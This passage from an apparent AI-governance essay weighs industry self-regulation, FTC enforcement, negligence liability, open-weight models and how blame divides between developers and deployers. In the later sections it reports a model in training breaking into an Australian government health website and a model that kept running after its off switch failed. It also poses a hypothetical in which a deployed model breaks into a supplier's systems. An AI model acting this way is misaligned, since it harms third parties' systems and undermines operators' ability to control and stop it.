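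In the invented case, peer reviewers might well recognise the danger sooner than a government inspector would, but they could not stop the launch. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO's warnings achieved little until the government ordered a shutdown. Victor himself says the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. If he is right, peer review in AI would lack the threat of government intervention that helped it work in nuclear power.

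Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are also hopeful about cooperation between companies. They draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argue that industry groups can use companies' expertise and resources without imposing excessive burdens. They address five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators, so they evidently expect public authorities to play some part. The most successful examples from both industries involved a regulator with power over every company.

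### Enforcing a voluntary promise

As the Cato Institute suggests, the FTC could in principle punish a company for breaking its published safety promises. Ferguson has said that the FTC's work on AI focuses on companies that advertise more than their products deliver (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). If the developer in the invented case launched above its threshold while telling customers it never would, the FTC would have a plausible claim against it. The FTC could also demand the test results.

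But this mainly enforces honesty. A developer that openly raised its threshold before launching might endanger the public without deceiving anyone. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to matter to customers, while the victims of an attack on a power grid may never have bought anything from the developer.

The FTC also works slowly. For a first deception it usually obtains an order to stop, and the company faces large fines only if it breaks that order. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn for breaking it. Enforcement also depends on political support. Ferguson says the president sets federal AI policy, and Fladgate reports that President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". The FTC could deter plain lies, but it is unlikely to stop a launch in three weeks.

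Victims may have a better remedy in an ordinary negligence lawsuit. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what a careful company would have done. A company also cannot always defend itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though most did not, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

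By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape liability just by lowering its own threshold, though doing so might well protect it from the FTC. The victims would still have to prove that the model made the attack possible, which could be difficult if the attacker also used other tools. And a court can award no more than the company has.

### Where the older industries are a poor guide

All of these designs borrow from industries that differ from AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear technology, including many about weapons. Critics of the analogy say that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz answers that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

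Having few frontier developers makes it easier for them to reach an agreement and notice who breaks it, but it also means fewer companies have a stake in one another's safety. In the earlier example of ten firms, a control that cost 10m a year saved the industry 11m. With three firms and the same losses for each, it would save only 4m, so the industry would not want it. For the industry to break even, each of the two rivals would have to lose 400m from an accident instead of 100m. AI developers may not lose that much, since they could also gain customers from a rival's disaster.

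Testing is another weak point because a developer may replace a model within months, while an airliner's design stays much the same for years. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls an audit before release "a moving target" for this reason. It adds that experts disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A standards body could therefore act honestly and competently but still approve a model using a test that measures the wrong thing.

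A model can also do harm before its release. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in training broke into an Australian government health website. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general e-mail inbox that staff checked once a day (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026)). On 20 September an automatic off switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An agency with only the power to block releases could not have stopped either incident.

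Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers may use their best models internally for long periods to build better ones, with less and less human oversight. Nuclear law is a better guide than aviation here, because a company needed permission to build a reactor as well as to run it. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show that its test environment was secure before training began. Australia's proposal is a step toward such a rule, since it would require security controls at every stage of development.

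Models with open weights are even harder to fit into these designs. The weights are the numbers that make a trained model work, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run or alter the model. Nobody can then recall the weights, whereas the FAA could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes. Hassabis would apply his tests to open and closed models from every country, though he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. The companies planning their own authority do not expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round. Meta rejects oversight by any outside body, public or private, and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

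For a model with open weights, the decision three weeks before release is therefore final. If the fix failed, the developer of a closed model could switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This difference is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights.

### The developer and the business that uses the model

Most people will encounter a model through a deployer, a business that builds it into a product or uses it in its own work. Suppose the developer launches on time, and a logistics company gives the model its network passwords and lets it act without approval. During a routine task, the model breaks into a supplier's computers. The developer knew what the model could do, and the logistics company chose how much access to give it.

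On 4 December, executives from the largest AI companies attended the launch of King Charles III's Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Under the principles, developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but the principles don't define a fair share, and The National reports that they aren't meant to shape regulation. What the logistics company could foresee depends on what the developer told it. If the developer withheld the test result, it bears most of the blame. Similarly, the pilots of the first 737 MAX that crashed could hardly guard against software that Boeing had left out of their manual.

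Kierans and colleagues argue that developers should remain clearly responsible for harm that others do with their models. They draw on nuclear power, where a plant's operator is liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. But the operator is closer to a company that deploys an AI model, and the developer is closer to the reactor's manufacturer. In 1957, General Electric, one such manufacturer, got Congress to protect it from large claims. Nuclear law could therefore support the opposite conclusion.

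A better reason to hold the developer responsible is that it can often prevent harm after deployment. The developer of a closed model usually runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, whereas a manufacturer can't switch off a reactor it has sold. Responsibility should depend on who can prevent the harm, which varies from case to case.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who should mainly answer for it |
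|---|---|---|
| The developer hid a dangerous test result | The developer | The developer |
| The deployer ignored a clear warning and gave the model passwords it didn't need | The deployer | The deployer |
| A closed model misbehaved for days and nobody stopped it | Either of them | Both, according to what each could see |
| A user removed the safeguards from an open-weight model | The user, or the developer before it published the weights | The user, and the developer if its tests had shown the danger |

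Deployers can already do some of this. Tam advises them to check what their contracts require developers to report, limit what a model can access, and make sure they can turn off its ability to act on its own. A large bank may be able to negotiate for test results, but a small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. The law could help by requiring developers to give every business customer the results of dangerous-capability tests, and by barring contract terms that shield developers from liability for results they withheld.

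A developer that uses its own model before release has no customer to share the blame with. It knows the test results, decides what the model can access and can shut it down. But outsiders see least at that stage, so unless the law requires the developer to report what happens during training and internal use, people harmed by the model may not know whom to hold responsible.
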